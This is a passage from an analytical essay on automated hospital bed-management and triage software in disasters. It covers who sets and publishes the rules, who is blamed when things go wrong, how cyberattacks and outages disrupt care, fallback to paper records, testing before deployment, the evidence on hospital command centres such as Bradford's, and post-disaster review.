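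Patients should be able to appeal without a forceful relative at the bedside. The California Department of Public Health wants hospitals to let disabled and older patients bring a helper even when visitors are restricted, and to appoint a specialist or ombudsperson with authority to arrange what disabled patients need. The *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*, the April 2026 position of Germany's disability organisations, goes further, calling for trained patient representatives who take part in triage decisions and for a written record of the facts and assumptions behind each decision. Such a representative could catch the Glasgow Coma Scale problem before it lowered a patient's priority.

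### Who agrees to the rule

California's guidelines assign rationing decisions to a triage team that has no responsibility for the patient's care. The team uses information from the bedside clinicians, and a small hospital can use a regional team working remotely. Doctors therefore don't have to argue for their own patient while judging someone else's, and similar patients are more likely to get similar decisions. However, the team has never met the patient, so it depends heavily on the data it receives. The guidelines call the process "far more important than the specific clinical decision tools", which suggests that a better triage score would not be enough by itself.

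The guidelines also require hospitals to base their policies on documents that the public helped to shape, to communicate openly during the crisis, and to seek meaningful public involvement as far as possible, including when they revise the policies afterwards. According to the guidelines, the fullest kinds of consultation may be impossible once a crisis has begun. This is a strong reason to settle priority rules in advance and to stop software vendors from changing them during a disaster.

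Consultation may produce a rule that the software's designers don't want. The German disability organisations would allow doctors to ask whether each patient has a realistic chance of surviving intensive care, but not to compare the chances of patients who do. That would rule out ranking patients by SOFA score, and leave a lottery or first come, first served. Supporters of saving the most lives would object, though they would have a weak case if the alternative were New York's original guideline. The organisations also want at least as much influence over the law as the medical societies have. That seems fair, since much of the disagreement is about values, on which doctors have no special expertise.

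A hospital should publish the coded rule as well as the policy document, because programmers have to fill gaps in the policy. New York's, for example, doesn't assign a colour to a score of 7. The hospital should include examples of patients and the priority each would get, so that people can object to the rule the software actually uses. Publication might help a few doctors exaggerate their patients' scores, but doctors can learn the rule anyway, and publication is usually the only way patients' families can learn it.

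### Blaming the last person

If a transfer recommended by software goes wrong, the nurse who accepted it is the easiest person to blame, because her name is next to the decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone" because the human operator takes the blame and shields the system, much as the front of a car absorbs the impact of a crash. A hospital could even add an approval step mainly so that someone else is responsible when the software fails.

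Individual staff can quickly come under scrutiny after a disaster, as happened after Hurricane Katrina. In 2006 Louisiana authorities arrested a doctor and two nurses from Memorial Medical Center over allegations that they had hastened patients' deaths. A grand jury declined to indict the doctor in 2007. The lawsuit over the hospital's own preparations was not settled until 2011. No software was involved, but staff who remember such cases have good reason to be nervous about approving a machine's recommendations.

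Hospitals and their insurers usually pay the damages, but the nurse's licence and reputation are still at risk, and she could face a criminal charge. One argument for giving reviewers some personal responsibility is that they will otherwise stop checking. This is reasonable, since a person who approves 40 transfers without reading any of them has done something wrong. But the threat of blame can improve a review only if the reviewer can do it properly. If there isn't enough time, the threat will mostly make people reject good recommendations or refuse the job.

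The nurse's responsibility should match her control. She had two minutes, and her screen didn't show that a test was missing, so the rule's owner and the managers who set that pace should answer for the transfer. Much more of the responsibility would be hers if the screen had shown a clear warning and she had had ten minutes and the authority to refuse. Removing her from the process would also protect her, but the family would then have no one to question before the ambulance left.

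## Keeping care going when the software fails

In the last example, the hospital's bed program kept running through the earthquake, but a real earthquake could shut it down by cutting the power or the network. The program can also give wrong results while every computer works, because nurses who are busy with casualties stop recording which patients have moved. A fault at a distant supplier can also disable it, as can a cyberattack, in which case the loss of the software may itself be the disaster the hospital has to handle.

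### What cyberattacks do to patients

The best evidence on software failure in hospitals concerns ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation's computers until it pays. In *Hacked to Pieces*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) matched data on attacks on US hospitals with claims from Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. Attacked hospitals treated 17% to 24% fewer patients in the first week, and patient numbers recovered within three weeks. Deaths in hospital rose by 34% to 38% among patients already there when the attack began.

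An earlier draft, a working paper by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay covering 74 attacks on 163 hospitals, suggests that the death figures are less certain than they look. Deaths rose by 21% or 36%, depending on the comparison group. That is about one extra death per 100 patients, and the 21% estimate could be due to chance (P = .07). Deaths within 30 days of discharge showed no similar increase, so some of the extra deaths may have been patients who would otherwise have died soon after leaving the hospital.

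Nearby hospitals took in nearly all the displaced emergency patients, and the draft found no rise in deaths there. But an average over many hospitals can hide harm to the few patients for whom minutes matter, and the neighbours do come under strain. In May 2021 ransomware hit four San Diego hospitals that handled about a quarter of the region's inpatients, and the disruption lasted four weeks. Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023), in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, measured what happened at two emergency departments nearby:

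| | Four weeks before | Four weeks of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Patients a day | 218 | 251 |
| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 |
| Patients who left before a clinician saw them | 158 | 360 |
| Median wait for a treatment space (minutes) | 21 | 31 |
| Median stay in the department before admission (hours) | 10.2 | 13.7 |
| Suspected strokes | 59 | 103 |

Stroke treatment didn't get slower, despite many more cases. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes that spring may have contributed. Still, it suggests that when a large hospital's data disappear, a regional program should expect neighbouring hospitals to fill up, even if their latest counts show enough free beds.

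The same thing was happening in New Hampshire in late 2026. Monadnock Community Hospital had been diverting ambulances since 9 November because of a cyber incident. By early December, Cheshire Medical Center was also asking crews to take noncritical patients elsewhere when it was safe, according to EMS1's *Cyber incident puts N.H. hospital on diversion, stresses another* (2026).

A hospital may also switch off working software to protect it. When attackers hit the University of New Mexico's health system in October 2026, staff received phone alerts instructing them to unplug all desktop computers and take their mobile devices off the hospital Wi-Fi, as Greig (2026) reports in *University of New Mexico hospital diverts ambulances after cyberattack*. Staff couldn't have used a bed-management program on those desktops even if the attack hadn't affected it. The system, which has the state's only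 burn unit and only top-level trauma centre, diverted ambulances for about two hours.

### One supplier, many hospitals

The largest recent failure came on 19 July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, rather than an attack, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025), a University of California San Diego study, used scans of hospitals' internet services and found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals (34%). The scans covered only services visible from the internet and don't show whether any patients were harmed.

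Two events in 2026 were smaller but closer to the problem of moving patients:

- In April ransomware hit ChipSoft, whose records system runs in roughly 70% of Dutch hospitals, according to The Record. ChipSoft disabled several connections as a precaution. At least eleven hospitals took their patient portals offline, IO+'s *Cyber attack hits Dutch patient records holder ChipSoft* reports.
- In August a malfunction at a shared service organisation disrupted five hospitals in southwestern Ontario and delayed care, including scans. Technicians had restored 80% of the affected systems by the next morning, as described in Windsor News Today's *Area hospitals hit with critical technology malfunction on the weekend* (2026).

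Running the software locally gives some protection. ChipSoft reported that the attack hadn't affected institutions that managed its software themselves or through another company, according to the Princess Máxima Center (2026), a Dutch children's cancer hospital that was one of them. Even so, the hospital temporarily could not exchange medical documents digitally with other hospitals (*Measures regarding patient records*, 2026). Its doctors could still open their patients' records, but in a mass transfer the receiving doctors need the records too.

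Sharing a software supplier undermines load balancing because it can make hospitals fail together. Suppose each of five hospitals has a 1% chance of losing its software on a given day. If the failures are independent, all five fail on the same day about once in ten billion days. If all five depend on one supplier that fails on 1% of days, this happens about every three months. Each hospital is down equally often in both cases, but a hospital that fails alone can get help from the other four, which is impossible when all five fail together.

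Sharing a system can still be worthwhile, because a small hospital's own system may fail more often than a large supplier's, and hospitals on the same system can exchange data more easily. A reasonable compromise is to stagger updates, so that one hospital runs a new version for a few days before the others install it, and to keep the regional bed list and the patient records on systems from different suppliers.

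### Noticing that the data are wrong

Failed data often look calm, since a bed count stays level when nobody updates it. The software therefore has to look for signs of failure, and a sensible sequence would be:

1. Check that each feed is alive. Every hospital's system sends a short signal every five minutes, even if no patient has moved. Three missed signals mean that the feed has failed. Without such a signal, a broken connection looks the same as a quiet afternoon.
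2. Check the arithmetic. If a ward had 28 patients at noon and has since recorded three arrivals and two departures, it should have 29. A report of 19 needs an explanation.
3. Compare independent sources. If ambulance crews have delivered 14 patients to a hospital in an hour and it has registered two, its staff have probably fallen behind.
4. Ask a person. Someone phones the ward and counts.

The third check also offers some protection against deliberately false data. An intruder could cause ambulances to be sent to a full hospital by making it look empty. If the intruder altered every number consistently, the false data would pass the arithmetic check, but it would be harder to make the ambulance service's separate records agree as well. Comparing two screens that draw on the same database would not help, because both would show the same false data.

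If a feed fails any of these checks, the software should stop making changes that depend on it and alert a named person. It shouldn't resume them on its own when the feed returns, because the first data after an outage may be hours old.

### An outage with patients on the road

In the earlier transfer example, hospitals A, B and C have 100 beds each and 118, 90 and 80 patients, and the plan sends 10 patients from A to B and 8 to C. Suppose the network fails at 14:00, when four patients have reached B and two have reached C. Ambulances are carrying three more to B and two more to C. The other seven, three for B and four for C, are still at A. Minutes later, six people hurt in a nearby crash arrive at B by car and take its last six beds.

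The software, or the people who take over from it, could respond in three ways. The last row shows what happens if people take over without knowing who is on the road.

| Response | Patients at A | Patients at B | Patients at C | Patients above capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the last plan and carry it out | 100 | 106 | 88 | 6 |
| Return to normal rules and turn the ambulances back | 112 | 100 | 82 | 12 |
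| Hand over to people who have a current list | 100 | 100 | 94 | 0 |
| Hand over without a list, position after two hours | 107 | 103 | 84 | 10 |

Freezing the plan needs no phone calls and would have worked perfectly if not for the crash. Because of the crash, it puts B six patients over capacity while C has 12 empty beds.

Returning to normal rules gives the worst result here because it sends five patients back to a hospital that was already too full for them. The result would be far worse if hospital A were on fire, because the normal rule of going to the closest hospital assumes that the hospital is open.

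A coordinator with a current list can phone B, learn that it is full, and radio the three crews heading there to go to C instead. The seven patients still at A then also go to C. Without a list, the coordinator has to work out who left, in which ambulance and for where, while the three crews reach B and the seven patients wait at A.

The best design combines the first and third responses. The software should let patients already on the road continue their journeys and keep their reserved beds, as it would after someone pressed a stop control, but it should not start any new journeys. People then take over, beginning with the patients on the road.

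The frozen part of the plan also needs an expiry time. If planners had kept five of B's beds in reserve and B normally received three unplanned patients an hour, the reserve would last 100 minutes. The crash would have filled those beds at once, so the first phone call shouldn't wait for the expiry time.

The right fallback also depends on what the software was controlling. A restriction on fluids can stay at its last setting for days because doctors can override it. Ambulance crews can go back to taking patients to the closest open hospital once a dispatcher has confirmed which ones are open. At a crash scene, START's usual order is a good fallback because crews already know it. For ventilators, the safe default is to let patients keep the ones they have until a committee meets.

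### Working on paper

When software fails, a printed list of patients may be the most useful piece of paper in a hospital. ASPR TRACIE's *Information Technology Failures/Cyber Incidents* describes a hospital where a fire knocked out most major systems. Staff used a list of every patient's name and unit, printed that morning, to evacuate and track patients. Without such a list, hospitals can lose track of patients. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a 2026 review, includes reports from social media of staff losing patients inside the hospital after bed monitoring failed.

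During a disaster, a hospital with an automated bed program should print a list every hour on a printer connected by cable. Besides each patient's name and bed, it should show:

- every transfer under way, with the crew's phone or radio contact, the destination and the reserved bed
- patients approved for transfer who haven't left
- the emergency rules in force, when they expire and who can extend them
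- direct numbers for the bed managers at the other hospitals.

For medical records, ASPR TRACIE suggests that staff use the read-only copy most systems keep, and transfer key information to paper if they expect the outage to last about six hours or more. For bed placement, however, the bed manager should start a paper or whiteboard list immediately, because the plan in the example was wrong within minutes.

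ASPR TRACIE also recommends keeping some laptops off the network and delaying their software updates. Such a laptop would have escaped the CrowdStrike update. Wards should start with enough paper forms for 48 hours, but the *Incident Response Guide* (2025) from California EMSA, the state's emergency medical services authority, tells hospitals to prepare for four weeks or longer. Hospitals also need extra people to carry messages and write things down. Students, volunteers and retired staff can do much of this, and the retired staff may be the only ones who remember how to work on paper.

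A longer-term risk is that staff lose the skills they need when the software fails. ASPR TRACIE warns that a growing number of clinicians have never used paper records, and that some have never calculated a drug drip rate themselves. There is little direct evidence on whether bed managers lose their skill when software chooses the beds, but they too would no longer be doing the task themselves. If 15% of them leave each year, only 44% of the original group remain after five years, and the newcomers may never have placed patients without the program. The experienced ones will be out of practice. They may also have stopped phoning their counterparts at other hospitals and no longer know whom to call.

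ASPR TRACIE says staff should practise "on a routine basis" but gives no interval. One drill a year is probably too few. If four teams of bed managers share the shifts, each team would practise only once every four years with a yearly drill, but three times a year with a monthly drill that rotates between them. A drill could be as simple as placing patients by phone and whiteboard for two hours on a quiet day, with the program's screen hidden from the team and a supervisor watching it for safety. This makes the work somewhat less efficient, which managers may resent when the software has worked for years.

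### Putting the records back together

When the network returns, the software still has its data from 14:00. Suppose the coordinator sent all the transfer patients to C. The software lists 94 patients at B and six reservations for transfers, for a total of 100. B does have 100 patients, but six of them came from the crash, and the six with reservations are at C. Checking B's total would not reveal the error. If staff then register the crash patients without cancelling the reservations, the software will show 106 patients at B.

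Staff therefore need to match the records patient by patient:

1. Keep automatic changes switched off, and keep using the paper list.
2. Walk the wards and record who is in each bed.
3. Enter the moves made during the outage in order, with the time each one happened and who approved it.
4. Look for patients who appear in two places or none, and cancel reservations that no longer apply.
5. Compare the program's new recommendations with what the bed manager would do, then restore its permissions one at a time.

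Updating the bed list might take an afternoon, but updating medical records takes much longer because staff have to scan or retype the paper notes. ASPR TRACIE expects this to take weeks to months after a long outage. Some outside partners also won't reconnect until independent tests show that the systems are safe. ASPR TRACIE advises against standing down incident command as soon as the systems are running again. A drug given on paper at 15:00 may still be missing from the electronic record that evening, and a nurse who relies on that record could give it again.

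## Testing before a disaster and reviewing afterwards

A hospital may face only one major disaster in a decade, so it has to do most of its software testing without one. A sensible order is to replay past disasters, simulate invented ones, run the software on live data without acting on its decisions (shadow running), hold exercises with staff, use the software in a limited way during ordinary surges, and finally use it in emergencies. The early tests are cheap and can't hurt anyone, so the hospital should use them to find as many faults as possible.

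### Replaying past disasters

In a replay, testers feed the software the records of an old disaster and compare its recommendations with what staff did. Replays are good at exposing plain mistakes, such as sending a patient to a closed ward. Testers must supply each record at the time it originally arrived, including discharges that nurses recorded hours late.

The main limit is that records show only what followed from the choices people made. Suppose a replay covers 1,000 patients and the software agrees with staff about 900 of them, of whom 18 died. Staff sent the other 100 somewhere the software would not have, and 10 of those died. If the software had decided, anywhere from none to all of those 100 might have died, for a total of 18 to 118 deaths, compared with the actual 28. Researchers can narrow this range by looking at similar patients who went where the software would have sent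 the 100, but staff may have had unrecorded reasons for sending those patients there. The problem was easier in the ventilator simulations, because every patient had received a ventilator.

Records of the same incident may also disagree. Brauckmann, Ringe and Caviglia (2026), in *Digital coordination in mass casualty incidents*, studied 73 incidents around Hannover, Germany. The dispatch system and a newer digital coordination system recorded the same number of patient journeys in only 23.3% of incidents. In 17.8%, the first ambulance had left before the newer system logged any allocation. Software could pass a replay based on one set of records and fail a replay based on the other.

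The project should stop if the software recommends something prohibited in a replay and its developers can't explain why, or if its good results depend on information that nobody had at the time.

### Inventing disasters

Simulation lets testers test the software on disasters that haven't happened, such as an earthquake that closes two bridges during a flu wave, and repeat each one thousands of times with random variation. They should also run a simple rule, such as "closest open hospital", on the same disasters, because there is little reason to continue with software that can't beat it.

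Simulated patients usually go where the software sends them, unlike real crowds. Suppose 100 people are hurt near a hospital with 20 free beds, and two hospitals further away have 40 each. The software can place everyone if they all follow its directions. But if 50 people walk or drive to the nearest hospital, it is 30 patients over capacity before the software has made a decision. A rumour that this hospital has closed could send the same crowd somewhere else. Simulations also tend to leave out fatigue, so staff work as fast in their fourteenth hour as in their first.

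Testers can add rough versions of all this, for example by making staff 30% slower after ten hours. But they will mostly be guessing the numbers, so they should check whether the software still does better with different guesses. A separate team should build the simulator, because otherwise the software and its test may share a mistake, as when the Sacco method's simulations counted survivors using the curves that had produced its plans. The project should stop if a small, plausible change in the assumptions makes the software worse than the simple rule.

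### Shadow running

Shadow running exposes the software to real data, including data that are late, missing or contradictory. It shows how often data feeds fail and how often recommendations are out of date before anyone could read them. Reviewers can also compare the software's choices with the staff's, preferably without knowing which is which. If they find 90% of 400 recommendations acceptable, the true figure is probably between 87% and 93%.

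However, the software's decisions have no consequences in this test, so some serious faults can't appear. In the earlier example, the software overfilled hospital C because it used old bed counts. In shadow running, staff would keep placing patients sensibly, so C would never fill up and each recommendation would look reasonable. The overflow would appear only in a simulation or in real use.

Testers should calculate the acceptance rate separately for the busiest days. If reviewers accept 92% of recommendations overall but only 70% on the busiest tenth of days, the project should stop, because a disaster will probably be worse than those days.

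### Exercises with staff

An exercise adds real staff and is the best chance to see whether they notice bad advice. Testers should plant some wrong recommendations without saying where. They should also disconnect the network halfway through and see whether staff can locate every patient in transit. The project should stop if staff accept most of the dangerous errors or lose track of patients.

Staff in an exercise are usually rested, know that nobody will die, and may have been expecting it for weeks. There are also never enough exercises to rule out rare failures. If the software fails in a share p of disasters, the chance that n exercises all go well is:

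(1 − p)^n

If the system had a 10% chance of failing each exercise, it would still pass 30 in a row about 4% of the time. So after 30 successes in a row, the hospital can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 10%. After n exercises without a failure, this limit is roughly 3 ÷ n. Lowering it to 1% takes about 300 exercises without a failure, or 75 years at four a year. A single failure in 30 exercises raises the limit to about 15%. These figures assume that the exercises resemble real disasters.

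Hospitals can test parts of the system more often. For instance, they could send 300 test pages to off-duty staff in a month. But they would learn little from such tests about how the parts work together.

### Limited use, and what happened in Bradford

The next step is to let the software affect real patients during ordinary surges, on a few wards and with few permissions. Most of the evidence at this stage concerns command centres, which mainly display information and raise alerts.

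The best evaluation is of the command centre at Bradford Royal Infirmary, an 800-bed English hospital. The centre opened in late 2019, with up to 30 staff and eight large screens. *Implementing an artificial intelligence command centre in the NHS* (Johnson, McCrorie and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole study, which the country's public health research funder paid for. Several of the researchers worked at the hospital's research institute, so they were more independent of the vendor than of the hospital.

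The researchers combined hospital records from January 2018 to August 2021 with 72 hours of observation and 19 staff interviews. For comparison they chose Huddersfield Royal Infirmary, 15 miles away, which belongs to a hospital group of similar size and also serves a deprived area. *Effect of a hospital command centre on patient safety* (Mebrahtu, McInerney and colleagues, 2023) reports the safety results. It uses an interrupted time series, which projects the earlier trend forward and measures how far later results depart from it. The table shows the change in the death rate among emergency admissions, in percentage points.

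| Start of each phase | Bradford | Huddersfield's hospital group |
|---|---|---|
| Programme to improve patient flow, July 2018 | −1.4 | −2.0 |
| First screens, May 2019 | −1.5 | −2.3 |
| Command centre activated, December 2019 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| Hospital-wide training resumed, May 2021 | −2.5 | −3.1 |

The falls in deaths in the Bradford column are not evidence of success on their own, because deaths fell at least as much in the comparison group and none of the differences between the two was statistically significant. The size of the falls is also doubtful. Only 1.5% of Bradford's emergency patients died in the first six months, so a fall of 2.5 percentage points must depend heavily on the trend the model projected from that short period.

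Readmissions within 72 hours did improve at Bradford relative to the comparison group, mainly because the comparison group's readmissions roughly doubled. That rise began before Bradford activated its command centre.

When the researchers counted only the technology as the change, and not the wider programme, they found no significant difference in deaths, readmissions or sepsis after surgery. The death rate fell by 0.3 percentage points after activation, with a plausible range from a fall of 1.0 to a rise of 0.4. Bradford had about 1,070 emergency admissions a week, so this range runs from 11 fewer deaths a week to 4 more. The researchers therefore didn't find a benefit, but they couldn't rule out a large one or some harm. Lengths of stay and waiting times didn't improve significantly either.

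Two events weakened the comparison. The pandemic arrived about three months after activation, and Huddersfield's staff visited Bradford and copied parts of its command centre. If command centres work, this copying would have made the difference between the sites look smaller.

Staff accounts of the command centre were much more positive than its measured results. Staff said it had helped them manage the pandemic, though they gave more credit to their new ways of working than to the technology. But nurses and doctors on the wards sometimes felt watched, and some may have delayed updating records because the command centre would respond by sending them new patients. The share of emergency visits with no recorded treatment time rose from 33.6% before the changes to 53.5% after activation. Johnson and colleagues attribute this to the pandemic, but it would be a serious problem if software gave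 staff a reason to make the data it relies on less accurate.

### Gains reported by other command centres

Operators elsewhere report much larger improvements. The examples below come from *Can we improve healthcare with centralized management systems* (Grosman-Rimon, Li and colleagues, 2023), a review by staff at a Toronto hospital, and from the American Hospital Association's *How Hospital Command Centers Streamline Patient Flow*, which relies partly on a software vendor's case study.

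| Command centre | Reported change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins | Emergency patients' wait for a medical bed: 9.7 to 6.3 hours | Grosman-Rimon and colleagues |
| Jefferson | Ambulance diversions: 86 to 7 a month | Grosman-Rimon and colleagues |
| Carilion | Transfers up 19%; average stay 0.3 days shorter | Grosman-Rimon and colleagues |
| AdventHealth | Emergency patients placed in beds over 23 minutes sooner | American Hospital Association |
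| Sutter Health, three pilot hospitals | Emergency visits 8% shorter; transfers and direct admissions up 29% | American Hospital Association |

These figures may be accurate, but they are weak evidence of what the command centres caused. *The Feasibility and Clinical Value of Establishing Hospital Capacity Command Centres* (Suarthana and Almeida, 2023) reviewed 16 centres for a Montreal hospital group. It found no randomised trials, and every study compared a hospital with its own past, without a control. Emergency patients' waits for a bed improved at all eight centres that reported them. Such consistent success is suspicious, because hospitals that spent millions for no benefit are probably less willing to publish.

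Hospitals also tend to buy a command centre after a bad year. If waits average 8 hours over the long run and managers act after a year in which they averaged 10, a return to the long-run average would cut waits by 20% even if the command centre had no effect. Hospitals usually make other changes at the same time, as Michigan Medicine did. Sutter first standardised how its hospitals admit, transfer and discharge patients, which might have shortened waits by itself.

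Operators can also choose which measures to report. Humber River, a Toronto hospital, opened its first command centre in 2017. In *A command centre implementation before and during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Grosman-Rimon, Wegier and colleagues (2024) report several 90th-percentile waiting times, meaning that one patient in ten waited longer. Between 2016 and 2021, the wait for an inpatient bed fell from 13.0 to 8.0 hours, while the wait for a first assessment by a doctor rose from 3.3 to 4.3 hours. The hospital could therefore report a 38% improvement or a 30% deterioration, depending on the measure it chose. Its overall death rate and its rate of events such as cardiac arrest after admission didn't change significantly. That might count as a success during a pandemic, but it's impossible to tell without a comparison hospital.

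The newest large claim comes from the Royal Melbourne Hospital, which opened its command centre (locally called a coordination centre) in 2023. The University of Melbourne's *Impact Evaluation of a Digital Coordination Centre in a tertiary hospital* reports that emergency patients' waits before admission fell by 35% and inpatient stays by 3.4%. It gives no margin of error and has no comparison hospital. The study's published plan, *Evaluating the implementation of a digital coordination centre in an Australian hospital* (2025), compares the hospital before, during and after the change. Two evaluators worked inside the centre as part of the team delivering it, and three of the plan's authors were hospital employees leading the project. Such close involvement is useful for improving the centre but makes the evaluation weaker evidence of how well it works. In *Study highlights value of Digital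 Coordination Centres*, the university reports that its interviews with 42 staff and other people involved found better coordination, faster decisions and a need to keep monitoring data quality.

Improving everyday patient flow could leave a hospital with less room for disaster patients. The Johns Hopkins command centre helped to raise occupancy from 85% to 92%. In a hospital with 1,000 beds, that would cut the number of empty beds from 150 to 80.

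A hospital group could get much better evidence by introducing the software at one hospital at a time, in random order. If eight hospitals start one a month, then after four months half of them have the software and half don't, and a flu wave would affect both halves. The project should stop if the software causes serious harm, if the hospitals using it do no better than the others, or if staff start recording less.

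### An acceptance checklist

A hospital should set its limits before testing starts, so that nobody can relax them after a disappointing result. The numbers below are suggestions, since no study has established the right ones.

| Check | Accept only if |
|---|---|
| Replays | At least 5 past surges, with no prohibited recommendations |
| Simulations | 1,000 runs of each of 10 disasters; worse than a simple rule in at most 5% of runs of any disaster |
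| Live data | Bed counts less than 15 minutes old at least 95% of the time; an alert within 15 minutes when a feed fails |
| Shadow running | At least 3 months; reviewers accept 90% of 400 recommendations, and 85% on the busiest tenth of days |
| Dangerous advice | None in 300 high-risk cases, which suggests a true rate below about 1% |
| Planted errors | Staff stop at least 24 of 30 |
| Workload | At most 12 recommendations an hour for each reviewer |
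| Software failure | Staff list every patient on the road within 10 minutes, in 3 exercises in a row |
| Stop control | No new actions after 1 minute |
| Limited use | At least 6 months with comparison hospitals; no clear rise in deaths or readmissions; missing records up by at most 2 percentage points |
| Fairness | No group moved or delayed more than 1.25 times as often as similar patients |
| Authority | No change in treatment order and no withdrawal of treatment without a person's approval |

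If the software fails a check, it should be repaired and then put through the test that would show whether the repair works. Good results on other checks shouldn't make up for the failure, because software that forecasts very well can still lose track of patients when the network fails.

### Emergency use

The first real disaster also tests the system with crowds and tired staff, but it provides only one outcome to learn from. Such evidence builds up slowly, as the Hannover study by Brauckmann and colleagues shows. Since 2021, dispatchers there have been able to use a system that shows each hospital's free capacity and helps them allocate casualties. The researchers searched seven and a half years of records, with more than 2.4 million dispatches, and found 43 usable incidents before the system was introduced and 30 after. None of the 30 later incidents was at an alert level above ten casualties,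 so the study can't show how the system would perform in a disaster like the one in Crans-Montana.

Patients didn't reach hospital significantly faster with the system. After adjustment for incident size, ambulances left the scene about 11 minutes later, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (P = .056). Yet the average recorded length of an incident fell from 315 minutes to 76, so a vendor could truthfully advertise a 76% reduction.

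New York adopted its ambulance rule, but the researchers reported no results from its use, which shows how easily this stage gets skipped. In an emergency, the person in charge should withdraw the software's permissions as soon as it exceeds them or sends a patient to a hospital that can't treat them. The project should not resume until a review has found the cause.

### Reviewing what happened

The review should cover more than the number of beds the hospital found.

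| Measure | What to count |
|---|---|
| Deaths | Everyone who died within 30 days, including those who were waiting, in an ambulance or at home after an early discharge |
| Delays | The longest waits as well as the average, and every postponed operation until it takes place |
| Transfers | Completed, cancelled and failed transfers, and journeys home |
| Overrides | Bad advice that staff accepted, and good advice that they rejected |
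| Burden | All of these by age, disability, race, income and district, plus the extra hours that staff worked |

A good overall result can hide a heavier burden on some patients. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 people and transfers 100 of them. If 200 of the patients come from a poor district and 40 of those are transferred, their transfer rate is 20%, compared with 7.5% for everyone else. Reviewers need to find out whether the patients' injuries explain the difference or whether the software favours moving people from one small hospital. A count of transfers also doesn't show whether the patients benefited, which is a weakness of the study of eight state coordination centres.

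Death rates from one disaster are rarely conclusive. If reviewers expect 10 deaths and there are 12, chance alone would produce at least that many about 30% of the time. Reviewers will usually learn more by reading individual cases. Knowing that a patient died makes almost any decision look worse, so some reviewers should judge each decision from what was on the screen at the time, without knowing the outcome.

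Someone from outside the hospital who didn't buy, build or run the software should lead the review. The team should include a clinician, an emergency planner, a data analyst, a patient representative and at least one person who worked during the disaster. The vendor should supply data and answer questions, but not write the findings. Interviews should start within a few days, before people's memories converge on a shared account. The hospital should publish the results within a set time, perhaps three months.

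The hospital should restrict the software immediately if the review finds a dangerous fault. Any other change needs more care, because a rule designed around the last disaster may do badly in the next one. The rule's owner should write down the proposed change and the harm it is meant to prevent. Testers should run the old and new versions on other disasters as well as this one. New York's revised ventilator guideline still needs such a test. A change to who gets treated first must also go back to the committee and public consultation that approved the rule. The hospital should then repeat shadow running and at least one exercise with the new version before restoring any of its permissions.
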